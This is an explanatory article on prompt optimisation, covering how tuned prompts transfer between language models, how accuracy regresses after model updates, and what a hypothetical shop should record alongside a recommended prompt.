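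*A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) compared automatic optimisation with careful manual tuning of nine skill descriptions on a production agent, and found no improvement. On average, a single-pass automatic rewrite scored 0.12% lower than the hand-tuned descriptions, and a search over several rounds scored 0.20% lower. Repeating the search typically changed a skill's score by about 0.78%, so neither difference means much. The automatic methods may have saved labour, but the extra rounds did not improve the scores.

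Other comparisons are mixed too. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025) used DSPy on five applications and found notable gains in some but only minor ones in others. *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question* (Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk, 2026), from the translation company Smartling, compared experts' prompts with GEPA's and found that the results depended on the task.

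### Why a prompt may fail on the next model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measure what a developer loses by keeping an old prompt after switching models. Their transfer gap for a task can be written as

$$g = a(p_{\text{old}}) - a(p_{\text{new}})$$

Here $a(p)$ is the new model's accuracy on the task with prompt $p$, and $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the best prompts for the old and new models, which in practice means the best that a search found. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.70% with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.47% with its own, a gap of −10.77 points. The gap was only −2.44 points when GPT-5 used Llama's best prompt.

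Such gaps arise partly because developers train models on different texts and with different message formats and human feedback, so the same instruction can have different effects. An optimiser also adds instructions to correct one model's mistakes, which another model may not make. Nubank found that GPT-4.1 looked up a customer's data without being told to, while GPT-5 followed its instructions more literally and often skipped that step. Adding one instruction to use the tools before replying fixed the problem.

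Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, worked on prompts that extract product details for Amazon's catalogue. They found that the task rules transferred reliably between models, but instructions about the output format and the provider's conventions often needed changes. Their program keeps the task rules and searches for new versions of the rest.

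On five models, adapting the text prompt this way raised F1 by 0.5 to 1.5 points over reusing the old one. The adapted prompts did about as well as experts' rewrites and took two days of human work per model instead of 60. But on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, F1 rose from 77.70% to 78.26% while the cost per request more than tripled.

Wang and colleagues' own method, PromptBridge, tries to avoid a new search for every task:

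1. It optimises prompts for both the old and the new model on a small set of practice tasks.
2. GPT-5 compares each pair of prompts and summarises how the new model's prompts differ.
3. For another task, GPT-5 rewrites the old prompt according to that summary, without any test examples from the task.

The table shows average accuracy on five programming benchmarks after a switch from GPT-4o. GEPA's prompts also came from training data outside those benchmarks.

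| New model | Old prompt reused | GEPA | PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 65.1 | 69.0 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 | 22.6 | 42.6 |

PromptBridge did best on all three, and GEPA's prompts made Llama perform much worse. But Wang and colleagues say that the reused prompt can also be seen as a default, so some of PromptBridge's gain may come from improving a plain prompt rather than adapting it to the new model. In an application with four agents, PromptBridge raised accuracy only from 87.59% to 87.80% when Llama replaced GPT-4o in every agent, and lowered it from 92.07% to 87.20% when Llama replaced GPT-4o only in the planning agent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

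Other studies disagree about how well prompts transfer between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% from each model's baseline. In one of Lemos and colleagues' applications, optimisation raised accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the new prompt did not help a cheaper model. Dropbox's relevance prompt, tuned by hand for OpenAI's o3, performed worse on the cheaper gpt-oss-120b. GEPA then cut the error from 8.83 to 4.86, on a scale where zero is perfect agreement with human ratings.

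By contrast, *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a program to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its prompts also raised the larger Pro model's score from 72.5% to 80%. This result covers only one task and one model family. Cheng, Li and colleagues found in *S2LPP* that models of different sizes tended to answer questions best with the same prompts. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Nubank's judges on GPT-4.1 Mini also increased agreement among seven models' verdicts, though this does not show that the verdicts were accurate.

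These results fit Venkataraman and colleagues' distinction. A prompt that explains the task, such as the shop's rule about lost parcels, should often still work when the model changes, but one that mostly corrects a particular model's habits is less likely to.

### Failures after an update

Even an update within one model family can make a prompt less accurate. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023), an early study, tested four toxicity-detection prompts on five versions of GPT-3.5, using two datasets. It treated every pair of versions as a possible update, and accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 resulting comparisons.

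Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In almost nine out of ten cases where accuracy improved, at least one correct answer was lost. On one dataset, a detailed instruction was the best prompt for the first four versions, but on the fifth it scored 8.7 points below a prompt with two examples.

The accuracy figures for that dataset can be misleading because only 41 of its 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that labelled every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the prompts. On the other dataset, where 42.5% of the discussions were toxic, 90% of the regressions were on toxic ones. An overall score would have hidden this, so Ma and colleagues recommend testing meaningful groups of examples separately. The shop would therefore test questions about refunds, deliveries and accounts separately.

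### Do old instructions become unnecessary?

Prompts tend to grow as developers add a line for each failure. In a small experiment from December 2026, Maruoka (*小実験で試す、1〜2年前に作りこんだプロンプト最適化*) used a small Qwen model to stand in for models of one or two years ago, and had it draw a park with a swing and a bench. Correcting its mistakes lengthened the prompt from 244 characters to 3,665, and some of the additions explained how a swing's ropes attach to its seat.

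For a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, Maruoka plans to remove parts of the long prompt and keep the shortest version that produces three acceptable drawings and scores at least as well on average as the full prompt. Three drawings of one scene are too few to establish much, and the same model draws and grades them. But a company could use the same procedure with proper test data.

There is stronger evidence that newer models gain less from further optimisation. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) tried four families of optimisers on strong reasoning models and found no gain on five outside benchmarks. Performance collapsed in three of five runs without a safeguard. For tasks that depend on knowledge the model lacks, the paper suggests using a larger model or searching for relevant documents instead.

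This does not show that old instructions are harmful. Rudyk and colleagues found that structured prompts sometimes made GPT-4o worse, but that model is from 2024. Nubank's experience with GPT-5 also shows that a newer model may need an extra instruction. There are still no direct tests of old production prompts on the strongest models of late 2026, so developers have to test their own prompts.

### What a recommendation should record

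A recommended prompt is only as good as its last test, so a tool should store the details of that test with the prompt. The shop's record might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact dated version, temperature, length limit and parser |
| Test date | 2 November 2026 |
| Test data | 780 messages from October that the optimiser never saw |
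| Overall result | 60 answers fixed and 21 broken, compared with the previous prompt |
| Refunds | 31 fixed, 4 broken |
| Deliveries | 17 fixed, 15 broken |
| Account questions | 12 fixed, 2 broken |
| The shop's own rules | A lost parcel counts as a refund if the customer asks for money |
| Corrections for this model | "Write nothing before or after it" |
| Previous prompt | Version 6, with the model it ran on |
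| Next test | Before any change of model, and otherwise monthly |

The exact model version matters because a provider can redirect a general model name to a newer model without notice. OpenAI did this twice with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, according to Ma and colleagues. A monthly run on the same messages would catch such a change. The shop should also test again when its refund policy, its parser or the kind of messages it receives changes. If a language model scores the answers, the record should include that model's version too, because updating it could change the scores while the application stays the same.

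Venkataraman and colleagues' system keeps the last working prompt and returns to it if a new one fails its checks. After the model changes, this fallback works only while the old model is still available, because the old prompt may fail on the new one. The shop should therefore start testing before the provider retires the old version.

For that test, the shop could run three prompts on the new model: the current prompt, an adapted version, and a short prompt containing only the shop's own rules and the required format. If the short prompt does as well as the current one, the shop can drop the corrections it wrote for the old model.
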